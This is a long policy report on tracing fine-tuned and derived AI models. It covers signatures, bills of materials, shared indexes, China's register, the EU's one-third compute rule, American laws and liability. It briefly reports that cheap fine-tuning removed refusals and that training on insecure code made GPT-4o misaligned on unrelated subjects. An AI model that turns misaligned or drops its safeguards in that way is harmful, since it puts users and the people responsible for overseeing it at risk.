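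A signature shows who vouches for a model's files but doesn't prove who made them. Someone can download a signed model, remove the signature and sign the same files as their own. The Coalition overstates the benefits when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature could also help prove which company published a faulty model.

### Signing a derivative

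Quantizing or merging a model produces new weight files with new hashes, so the original signature no longer matches. The signature check can't distinguish harmless rounding from sabotage. Fine-tuning also breaks the match, unless it produces a separate LoRA adapter. In that case, the base model's files stay unchanged and still pass the check, even though the adapter may completely change the model's answers.

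The Coalition wants everyone who makes a derivative model to sign it. Suppose Alibaba signs a Qwen model. A medical software company checks that signature, fine-tunes the model and signs the new files, along with a statement that contains the hash of Alibaba's original. A clinic can then follow the chain back to Alibaba. If the software company doesn't sign the files and the statement, the clinic has an unsigned model with no link to the original.

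Besides hashes, the Coalition suggests that the signed statement record how a model was made and from what, or how it scored on a particular test. The signature proves who reported the score, but the score may still be wrong. A publisher that lies mainly risks losing its customers' trust. When the Coalition's paper came out in September 2025, the OpenSSF software could sign the list of files but did not yet support signed statements about how a model was made.

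### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of what went into a product. Software companies already use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty component. For AI, the list can include the base model and the training data. ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the bill of materials is a separate record from the model's signature and from the description of how the model was built, though the same format can hold all three.

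SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main standards. Both started with ordinary software and later added fields for AI, SPDX in version 3.0 and CycloneDX in version 1.5. The table shows how a bank might fill in some of the fields for a mortgage assistant that it fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B.

| Information | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3.0 field | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, version | name, packageVersion | Mortgage assistant, 1.2 |
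| Supplier | supplier | suppliedBy | The bank |
| Hash | hashes | verifiedUsing | 64 characters for each file |
| License | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense | Apache 2.0 |
| Parent | pedigree: ancestors | descendantOf | Qwen3-8B, with its hash |
| Training data | datasets | trainedOn | 1,000 customer conversations from 2025 |
| Method | pedigree: notes | informationAboutTraining | LoRA, rank 16, four passes |
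| Test results | performanceMetrics | metric | 91% correct on 200 mortgage questions |
| Known limits | technicalLimitations | limitation | No test of refusals after fine-tuning |

The parent entry is more useful than the parent field on Hugging Face because it includes a hash, which identifies one exact version, but it is still only the bank's own claim. The 91% measures how well the model answers mortgage questions, not how it behaves otherwise. The last row may be the most informative, since a buyer can see from it what nobody has checked, but a supplier has little incentive to fill it in honestly.

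The fields in the table also leave out the system prompt and where the model is used. The bank can partly fix this with a second bill of materials for its chatbot, listing the model as one component. The bank could then search its own records for every product that contains a particular base model, but Alibaba couldn't unless the bank shared those records.

### A shared index of models

Warning people outside one company requires someone to connect their records. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central index of "unified model records". Each record is a structured file that software can read, with a version number and links to the models and datasets used to build the model. Someone who modifies a model would not have to write the whole record, because the new record can inherit most of its details from the parent model's.

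The idea comes from the indexes that programmers use for software packages. When someone reports a security hole in a package, a programmer can run a command that checks whether a project depends on it, directly or through other packages. Wang and colleagues want the model index to go further and notify the owners of affected models automatically. These notices could also cover changes to a dataset's license.

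Volunteers could write records for models whose makers hadn't written any. Companies could keep private records on their own servers and combine them with the public ones. A bank could then learn that its unpublished model descended from a faulty one without revealing that its model existed.

The public index had just over 50 records when the paper appeared. Wang and colleagues hoped that Hugging Face and Kaggle would eventually generate records during uploads, which is probably the only way to cover millions of models. Even then, uploaders would have to name the parent model, and many don't.

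### Cisco's definition of descent

An index also needs a rule for which models to link. In 2026 the networking company Cisco published one, the Model Provenance Constitution, after finding that reviewers could defend labeling the same pair of models as either related or independent.

Under Cisco's rule, two models are related if at least one of these conditions holds:

- training of one started from the other's trained weights
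- one learned from the other's outputs through distillation
- one is a quantized, pruned, merged or converted version of the other
- the two are identical copies
- a chain of such steps connects them

Cisco also lists eight kinds of similarity that don't make two models related, including a shared architecture, a shared tokenizer and separate training from the same random seed. For example, Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and tokenizer, but they are unrelated because a different team trained OpenLLaMA from scratch.

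Different sizes in the same family don't count as related either, which makes sense for the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. But Llama 3.2-3B does count as a derivative of Llama 3.1-8B under Cisco's rule, because it inherited some of the larger model's layers.

Cisco counts distillation as descent, although it also says that descent depends on a chain of weights. Including distillation makes its rule better for finding inherited faults than the one in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which requires inherited weights, but it is hard to decide what counts as distillation. Training on a million of another model's answers presumably does, while training on web pages that happen to include some chatbot text presumably doesn't. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic training data makes the boundary less clear and promises to revise the document.

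As evidence that one model derives from another, Cisco accepts a publisher's statement naming the parent, a technical comparison of the models, or a respected outside analysis. In unclear cases, it labels the models unrelated. It argues that falsely claiming a link does immediate damage, such as starting a license dispute, while other checks can catch a missed link later.

This is a sensible default for accusing a company of copying but a bad one for issuing a safety warning, where a missed link does more harm than a false one. A hospital that gets an unnecessary warning loses an afternoon to testing, but one that gets no warning may keep using a dangerous model. An index could store how strong the evidence is for each link, so that lawyers and safety teams could apply different thresholds.

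### Proving that a training run took place

A company can sign a false account of how it made a model. One way to check the account is to repeat part of the training. The company saves copies of the model during training and gives an auditor the data and settings. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with that next copy, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

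If the company saves a copy of the model at 100 equally spaced points, repeating five of the intervals takes about 5% of the original computing, or $1.10 for a $22 job. Five intervals chosen at random would include at least one faked interval 97% of the time if the company had faked half of the 100, but only 5% of the time if it had faked one. The auditor also has to see the training data, which a hospital may be unable to share.

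A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof of training can avoid this. The company first publishes something like a hash of its data, then produces a mathematical proof that a stated procedure turned that data into the finished model, without revealing the data or the model. Checking the proof can be quick, but generating it normally takes far more computing than the training, which would be a heavy burden for someone who spent $22.

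Some chips can instead sign a report of the software they are running, a feature of confidential computing. This adds much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but users have to trust the chip's maker. The Coalition for Secure AI still treats combining confidential computing with model signing as a subject for future research.

Even perfect proof would show only how someone made the model. For example, proof that Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on insecure code would not have revealed the emergent misalignment that resulted.

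### China's register

China has the most developed state register of this kind. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a hospital's internal assistant.

The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that Article 17 requires providers to assess their service's safety and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Apps that directly call an already filed model go through a simpler process, called registration, with the local internet regulator.

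The latest official figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated November 20. By the end of October, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had completed registration. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months and may soon outnumber filings.

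Apps already in use must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they rely on, either prominently or on the product's details page. This is the only record in this section that starts from the product people use, so a customer can look at the app and find out which model is behind it. Cursor's customers couldn't do that when Composer 2 launched.

According to Guangzhou's official guide to filing and registration, a company that files a model gives the authorities its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords, test questions, a safety assessment and information on its training data. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content controls switched on and one without, so officials can see how much the service's safety depends on those controls. Provincial officials review and test the service, then the national office reviews it again and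 issues a number.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two of their accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now only have to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou guide fits Sheehan's account better, at least for filing, because a model that fails the provincial tests has to be changed and resubmitted.

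The public learns much less than officials do. When the regulator first published the list in April 2024, it gave each model's name, company, region and filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. These details don't show how a model behaves, or even exactly which model it is. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single "DeepSeek" entry and that the list generally doesn't show version updates. In September and October 2026, the regulator reported a change to only one existing filing.

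Registered apps get less scrutiny than filed models. The Guangzhou guide exempts them from submitting the safety assessment report, presumably because the underlying model has already been assessed. But a system prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, as Grok's did in May 2025, and an app's maker can rewrite the prompt without making the app's registry entry inaccurate.

The authorities also take action after launch. In July 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reported that the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. The figure doesn't show how many of these products should have been on the register or what they did wrong, but it suggests the register covers only part of the market.

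### Tracing a recall

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had to find affected models by hand. PLIP, a model that connects medical images with text, was trained partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory discovered hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Wang and colleagues say PLIP's developers hadn't filtered rigorously for such images, but they don't show that any were among the 32,000.

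They then read papers and technical reports that mentioned PLIP and identified four published medical models that used it. Each model took at least two hours to review, and the whole search took over 60 hours, or about 15 for each affected model. The search found research models but did not identify any hospitals using them.

A signature on PLIP would not have helped at first, because it would have been as valid after the discovery as before. A bill of materials naming LAION-5B would have been more useful, since a hospital could have searched for the dataset directly. With a complete index, finding the four models would have taken seconds.

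Suppose the developer of an open-weight model discovers that it misreads drug doses and wants to know which products are affected. The table shows how much each record would help the developer identify them.

| Record | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Exact copies, if the people running them check | Derivatives, unless a signed statement names the parent |
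| Bill of materials | Models and apps whose makers listed the base model | Products with no list, and lists that companies keep private |
| Shared index | Recorded derivatives and their owners | Unrecorded models, and the products that use a recorded one |
| China's register | Public apps in China that registered under that model | Internal use, exact versions and products used only abroad |

The developer should therefore publish the hashes of the faulty files as well as the model's name. A clinic running the original can compare hashes, and a software company that fine-tuned the model can search its bills of materials for the name and warn its customers. A pharmacy running a quantized copy from an unknown uploader may find no match for either the hashes or the name. It would need a test of whether its copy descends from the faulty model, such as the free tool that Cisco released with fingerprints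 of about 150 base models.

Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from a derivative or made it worse, so someone still has to ask each model about drug doses after finding it. The records shorten the list of models to test. For PLIP, that alone would have saved most of a week and a half of full-time work.

### Who would comply and who would pay

Records can still help with recalls even if, as critics can fairly say, only honest developers will keep them. Someone selling a model for writing ransomware has no reason to sign it under their real name. But most of those who need a warning about drug doses are ordinary companies that would be glad to get it, and they often lack records because nobody asked for them.

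Platforms can also make records a condition of access. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model-sharing sites could reject uploads with invalid or incomplete signatures, and that companies could refuse to run models from publishers they don't trust. A cloud provider could ask for a bill of materials before hosting a model. A leading app store in China has already done something similar. Han Kun reports that it announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on July 31, 2023, telling developers that they lacked the required licenses.

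These conditions only affect people who need the platform, and they can push people toward sites with looser rules. They also give people more reason to have a record than to make sure it is correct. A platform can verify a signature automatically, but it has to compare the models to verify a claimed parent model.

The time and effort required are a stronger objection to some records than to others. Signing takes a single command with the OpenSSF software, and Kaggle's prototype required no extra work from the uploader. A bill of materials takes longer, but a program could copy most of it from the parent's record and the training settings. Filing with a regulator is much slower. Beijing has cut the average time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That delay would hurt a start-up that can fine-tune a model in an afternoon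 far more than it would hurt Alibaba. China's lighter process for apps avoids some of the burden but collects less information about them.

Trade secrets are the easiest concern to address. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, and a company can publish a hash of its training data now and use it later to show an investigator that the data hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues don't ask developers of hosted models to disclose how they trained them, and their system allows private records. China's regulator collects information on training data but published only basic details when it launched its list.

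Sometimes, though, a company keeps the parent model's name secret, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2. Such a company could give the name to a regulator or to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Had Cursor done so, Moonshot could have warned Cursor's customers through Cursor or the regulator, but outsiders would still have had to guess which model was the parent.

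## When the law treats a modified model as a new one

Outside China, signing a model or naming the model it was built from is mostly voluntary. EU law requires developers to document general-purpose models, and this duty can extend to someone who modifies one. But the threshold is so high that a company could fine-tune a small open-weight model on a million tokens about five million times before reaching it.

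### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the provider, the person or organization that develops an AI model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, as an indicator. A modification probably counts as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used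 to train the original model.

The rule applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

The rule also applies only when someone modifies another developer's model. The final guidelines make this explicit, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. OpenAI, for example, can retrain its own model as heavily as it likes without the Commission treating the result as a new model, though it must keep the model's documentation up to date.

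The modifier is harder to identify when a customer uses a provider's fine-tuning service. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A bank that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 supplies the training examples, but OpenAI keeps the weights, so the Commission might treat OpenAI as the modifier. The provider of a model on Hugging Face is the developer who uploaded it, not the site.

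### Working out the line

For a typical large language model, the Commission suggests this estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For every token, the computer does roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections, which gives the factor of 6. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

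Fine-tuning the same model on one million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP. The threshold equals the compute of five million such jobs. With a LoRA adapter, the number of jobs would be higher, because training skips the corrections to the frozen weights.

The number of weights is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out. In practice, the rule depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Here that threshold is 5 trillion tokens, and training on that many would cost about $2.2 million at Tinker's July 2026 price for a model of this size.

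If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the most advanced capabilities, and therefore systemic risk.

The lower fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 690 billion tokens for the 8-billion-weight model. That is still a very large amount of fine-tuning, but only about a seventh of the limit based on the model's actual training compute. Models usually enter each group by exceeding 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP, so the fallback is usually stricter than a third of their actual compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a stricter limit. The draft set a lower threshold for general-purpose models, which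 Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives as 10^22 FLOP. A third of that would be only 69 billion tokens for the same model.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near the threshold, but Cursor's Composer 2 probably reaches it. Cursor estimates that its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's. If all of that counts, Composer 2 is at about nine times the threshold.

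Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute, though training each one may have taken a great deal. When deciding whether a merged model has systemic risk, the Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that went into it. The guidelines don't specify whether the one-third test works the same way. If it does, anyone who merges two models that took equal compute to train will exceed the threshold in minutes, but otherwise hardly any merge will.

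It is also unclear whether several modifications are counted together. Suppose a company trains the 8-billion-weight model on 2 trillion extra tokens in each of three years. No single round reaches 5 trillion, but the total does. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running count in case the Commission combines the modifications.

### Why the line is so high

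The Commission gives several reasons for the threshold. A modification this large probably changes the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies building on it. It probably also uses a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, its developer can't reasonably foresee how so much further training will change that risk.

A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike. Training on the same data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many weights, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed FLOP threshold with less data.

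The European Commission also wants to protect innovation. In its answers to common questions, it says that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated subjects. Inexpensive changes can also improve a model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for enhancing a model after its main training. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

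The argument about what developers can foresee is also weaker than it looks, because it implies that they can anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. Emergent misalignment resulted from a very small modification and surprised the researchers who found it.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A threshold low enough to cover a model trained on ten harmful examples would also cover every bank that trains a chatbot on its own support transcripts. The Commission would be overwhelmed with harmless models and still have no way to identify the harmful ones.

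Under the guidelines, the legal test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. The Commission could therefore, in principle, count a cheap modification as significant if it greatly increased a model's systemic risk. In its published answers, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that removes a frontier model's safeguards for $20 could cite that statement to argue that it has not become a provider.

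### What a new provider has to do

A modifier whose model the law treats as new has less to do than a developer that trained a model from scratch. It must document only its own changes, including the new training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Modifiers who publish under a free and open-source license can skip the documentation and the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. They don't qualify if they charge for the model, limit it to research, or require companies with many users to get a special license.

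The exemption does not apply if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Keeping a model private doesn't always exempt a company from these duties. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to providing a service to others or that affects people's rights. A hospital's internal assistant could qualify, although it wouldn't appear in China's register.

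Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

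The EU's 2026 changes to the Act seem to have left the one-third rule in place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which made those changes, did not alter the main duties for general-purpose models. The Commission issued its original guidelines on these models on July 18, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to July 18, 2026, but this is more likely a slip in the year than a sign of a new version.

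### Who documents everything below the line

Nearly all modifications fall below the one-third threshold, and it isn't clear who has to document them. Orrick thinks the original provider implicitly remains responsible, even though somebody else made the changes. A modifier who releases the model under its own name or trademark may be an exception.

Orrick points out that this puts the original provider in an awkward position. The Commission's template for summarizing training content and the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice both call for information about fine-tuned versions, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider anything. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on patient records, the provider may be responsible for describing data it has never seen.

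The provider could reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for the clinic's changes. The guidelines treat later development as part of the original model's life if the provider does the work or someone does it on the provider's behalf, but they add that "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model". On that reading, the clinic isn't responsible either, because its changes fall below the threshold for a new model. Whether or not that argument holds, the documentation is likely to describe the base model and not the version the clinic is running.

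Orrick recommends that providers close the gap by contract. A provider can require customers to report modifications promptly, provide enough documentation, submit to audits and pay for updating the paperwork. It can also limit what customers may change and make them cover any fine that results from their breach. The license can state that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider.

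This could work for a company like OpenAI, which knows its customers. It is much less useful to Alibaba, because anyone can download a Qwen model without negotiating a contract. A developer that adds strict terms to its license also risks losing the open-source exemption, because the Commission requires that people be free to modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights, but a duty to report every modification doesn't obviously qualify.

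### High-risk uses

Article 25 of the AI Act sets a separate rule for AI systems, the finished products people build around models. The rule depends on what a company does with a system, not on how much computing it uses.

The Act classes some uses as high-risk, such as deciding whether someone is creditworthy. As Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, summarizes the rule, a company takes on a provider's duties in any of these cases:

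- It puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk.

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages, then rewrites the system prompt so that the chatbot recommends which applicants should get a mortgage. The one-third rule is irrelevant because the bank hasn't trained anything. But the bank becomes the chatbot's provider because the chatbot now has a high-risk purpose. The bank has to assess whether the chatbot meets the Act's requirements, run a quality management system and monitor the chatbot after launch.

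The company that sold the chatbot stops being the provider of that system. Under the 2026 amendments, it must give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. Regulators can fine companies that don't cooperate.

The seller can avoid all this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. Adding that sentence to the terms of sale is easy, so many sellers probably will. A bank that ignores the restriction would have a provider's duties but no right to the seller's help in meeting them.

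The amendments also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or tool for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider will get. The law exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A bank that builds its loan system on a downloaded Qwen model would therefore seem to need such an agreement with Alibaba. It's hard to see how that would work when the only document linking the two is a standard license.

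None of these rules apply yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the new start dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was August 2, 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

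Systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches its loan tool in November 2027 could keep using it unchanged. If it fine-tuned the model a year later, it might have to show that the change wasn't significant.

### American laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that took a different approach but never became law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

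For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, California's threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's. But California's threshold doesn't rise for models trained with more compute. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the EU's threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26, more than five times California's.

SB 1047 differed more from the EU's rule on smaller modifications, for which it kept the original developer responsible. The bill would have required the developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon, and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. Developers of open-weight models would have had a legal duty to make this tracking possible but no reliable way to do it.

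Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the EU's one-third rule.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A developer also has to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model. But a company that cheaply fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing the company itself has used or plans to use. SB 53 also drops the earlier bill's requirement that developers take care over derivative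 models made by others.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have covered distilled models, which are trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't override a state law without action by Congress or a court.

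### Regulating modifiers or the developers above them

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare two ways a government can deal with risky modifications. It can regulate the people who modify models, or make the original developers responsible for limiting what modifiers can do.

The main argument for regulating modifiers directly is that it lets a regulator act against the person who created the problem. Otherwise, a developer can comply with every rule and a modifier can then legally undo its work. With direct rules, well-meaning companies would also know what to check. Even a simple duty to register would let regulators see who is modifying models and how.

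Many modifiers are start-ups or individuals who can't afford lawyers. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules, expecting not to be caught. Modifiers may also be unable to judge how they have changed the base model.

Williams and colleagues offer a partial answer to the last problem. The original developer could write a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough, with a margin for expected changes. A modifier would then only have to show that its version stays within that margin. This seems workable for a company that adds product manuals to a chatbot. It would be harder for fine-tuning, because Fraser and colleagues found that chance alone can noticeably change a variant's safety score.

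Regulating the original developers avoids having to regulate thousands of small companies. Developers could check customers' identities, restrict risky fine-tuning, monitor use and test in advance how modifications might go wrong. Many developers already claim to do some of this.

Williams and colleagues see serious problems here too. A developer responsible for other people's changes may ban modification altogether or keep customers' conversations for longer. A company could also get around limits on its own training by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Many of the measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

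OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning has probably made that last problem worse, since some of its customers are likely to move to open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues nevertheless recommend regulating the original developers first. Governments should require them to consider likely modifications when they assess risk, and to add safeguards where feasible. For now, governments would give modifiers voluntary guidance. If modified models still cause enough harm, governments should regulate a small group of modifiers directly.

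Their suggested test for that group applies only if the law already covers the original model. A modifier would have duties if it deliberately or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if it had other reasons to think its change could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance in a dangerous field or a large amount of training compute. The modifier would have to register with a regulator and show either that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

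The table shows how this test and the two EU rules apply to four modifications, assuming the original is an advanced general-purpose model that the law already covers.

| Modification | EU one-third rule | Article 25 | Williams and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone strips out the safeguards with a few dollars of training | Almost certainly not | Only if the system is high-risk | Yes |
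| A company weakens refusals by accident while training on harmless data | Almost certainly not | Only if the system is high-risk | Only if it had reason to expect this |
| A bank turns a chatbot into a loan adviser with a new prompt | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A company trains for three times as long as the original developer | Yes | Only if the system is high-risk | Probably |

The proposed test is better than the one-third rule at catching deliberate tampering because it depends partly on the modifier's intent. If the law covered GLM-5.3, the test would also cover the modified version that its maker marketed for hacking. That person might not register, but a regulator could then act on that failure without first proving that the model had hurt anyone.

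Accidents are harder to cover, because a modifier could honestly claim not to have known that fine-tuning would weaken the model's refusals. Developers could reduce that problem by stating in their licenses that ordinary fine-tuning can have this effect. But if that warning alone brought a modifier under the rules, every company that fine-tunes the model would have to register, and the group of registrants would no longer be small. A narrower warning, such as one about particular kinds of training data, would not cover accidents that nobody predicted.

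Williams and colleagues accept that their criteria are imprecise. Modifiers may not be able to measure their compute, for example, in which case the rule could use the amount of training data instead. They defend the vaguer parts as necessary because techniques change quickly.

A bigger weakness is the plan to wait for evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases in which a modified model had caused harm, which they suggest is partly because the link is hard to prove. News reports about deepfakes, for example, rarely establish whether someone had modified the model that made them. Governments could wait a long time for proof that modified models are dangerous if nobody records which models were modified. This is a reason to introduce registration before the rest of the plan, at least for people who knowingly remove safeguards.

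## Who is liable when a customized model causes harm

Someone injured by a company's chatbot has to make a claim to get compensation, since a fine under the AI Act doesn't provide it. Three or four businesses may be involved in a customized model. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. A court trying to identify that party also has to decide what to do if the injured person can't prove what went wrong.

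### A wrong dose

Suppose a clinic buys a medication assistant from a vendor with 12 employees. The vendor fine-tuned a free open-weight model on 3,000 prescribing questions and used a system prompt to instruct it to consult the clinic's drug guide. A nurse asks how often a patient should take an arthritis drug. The right answer is once a week, but the assistant answers once a day. The patient follows the advice and suffers an injury that costs €300,000 in care and lost income.

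The base model may have had the error all along, fine-tuning may have introduced it, or the drug guide may have a misprint. Engineers can investigate by putting the nurse's question to the base model, the fine-tuned model alone and the complete assistant, many times each because answers vary. If the base model is wrong 3 times in 1,000 and the fine-tuned model 90 times, the share of errors due to fine-tuning is roughly:

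(90 − 3) ÷ 90 = 97%

If the base model is wrong 60 times, the share is only 33%. American civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not, so 97% would be enough to blame the fine-tuning and 33% would not. (The true share is higher if fine-tuning also fixed some of the base model's errors.)

The tests are cheap, but they require the weights, prompt and drug guide the clinic was using that day. If the vendor has replaced the model and deleted the old version, nobody can repeat them. A test of descent might identify a base model the vendor didn't record, but it can't recover a deleted variant.

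### The main kinds of liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is injured as a result. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Suppose €2,000 of testing would lower the chance of the €300,000 injury by two percentage points. The tests would prevent an expected €6,000 of harm, so skipping them looks negligent. Courts treat this as a guide and rarely have such exact numbers.

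Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful the manufacturer was. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the developer of a base model.

When several companies are jointly and severally liable, the injured person can collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards a patient €300,000 and finds the vendor 70% responsible and the base model's developer 30%, but the vendor has only €50,000. With joint and several liability, the patient can get the other €250,000 from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would pay €90,000 and the patient would get €140,000 in total.

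### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) treats software as a product, even when customers only use it through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it covers products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, one day earlier than in the original text.

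Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left before the deadline. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Directives don't normally create duties between private parties until a country adopts them, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would probably have to rely on older national law.

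The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination on their own, so if a bank's chatbot wrongly refused a customer a loan, the customer would have to seek compensation under another law.

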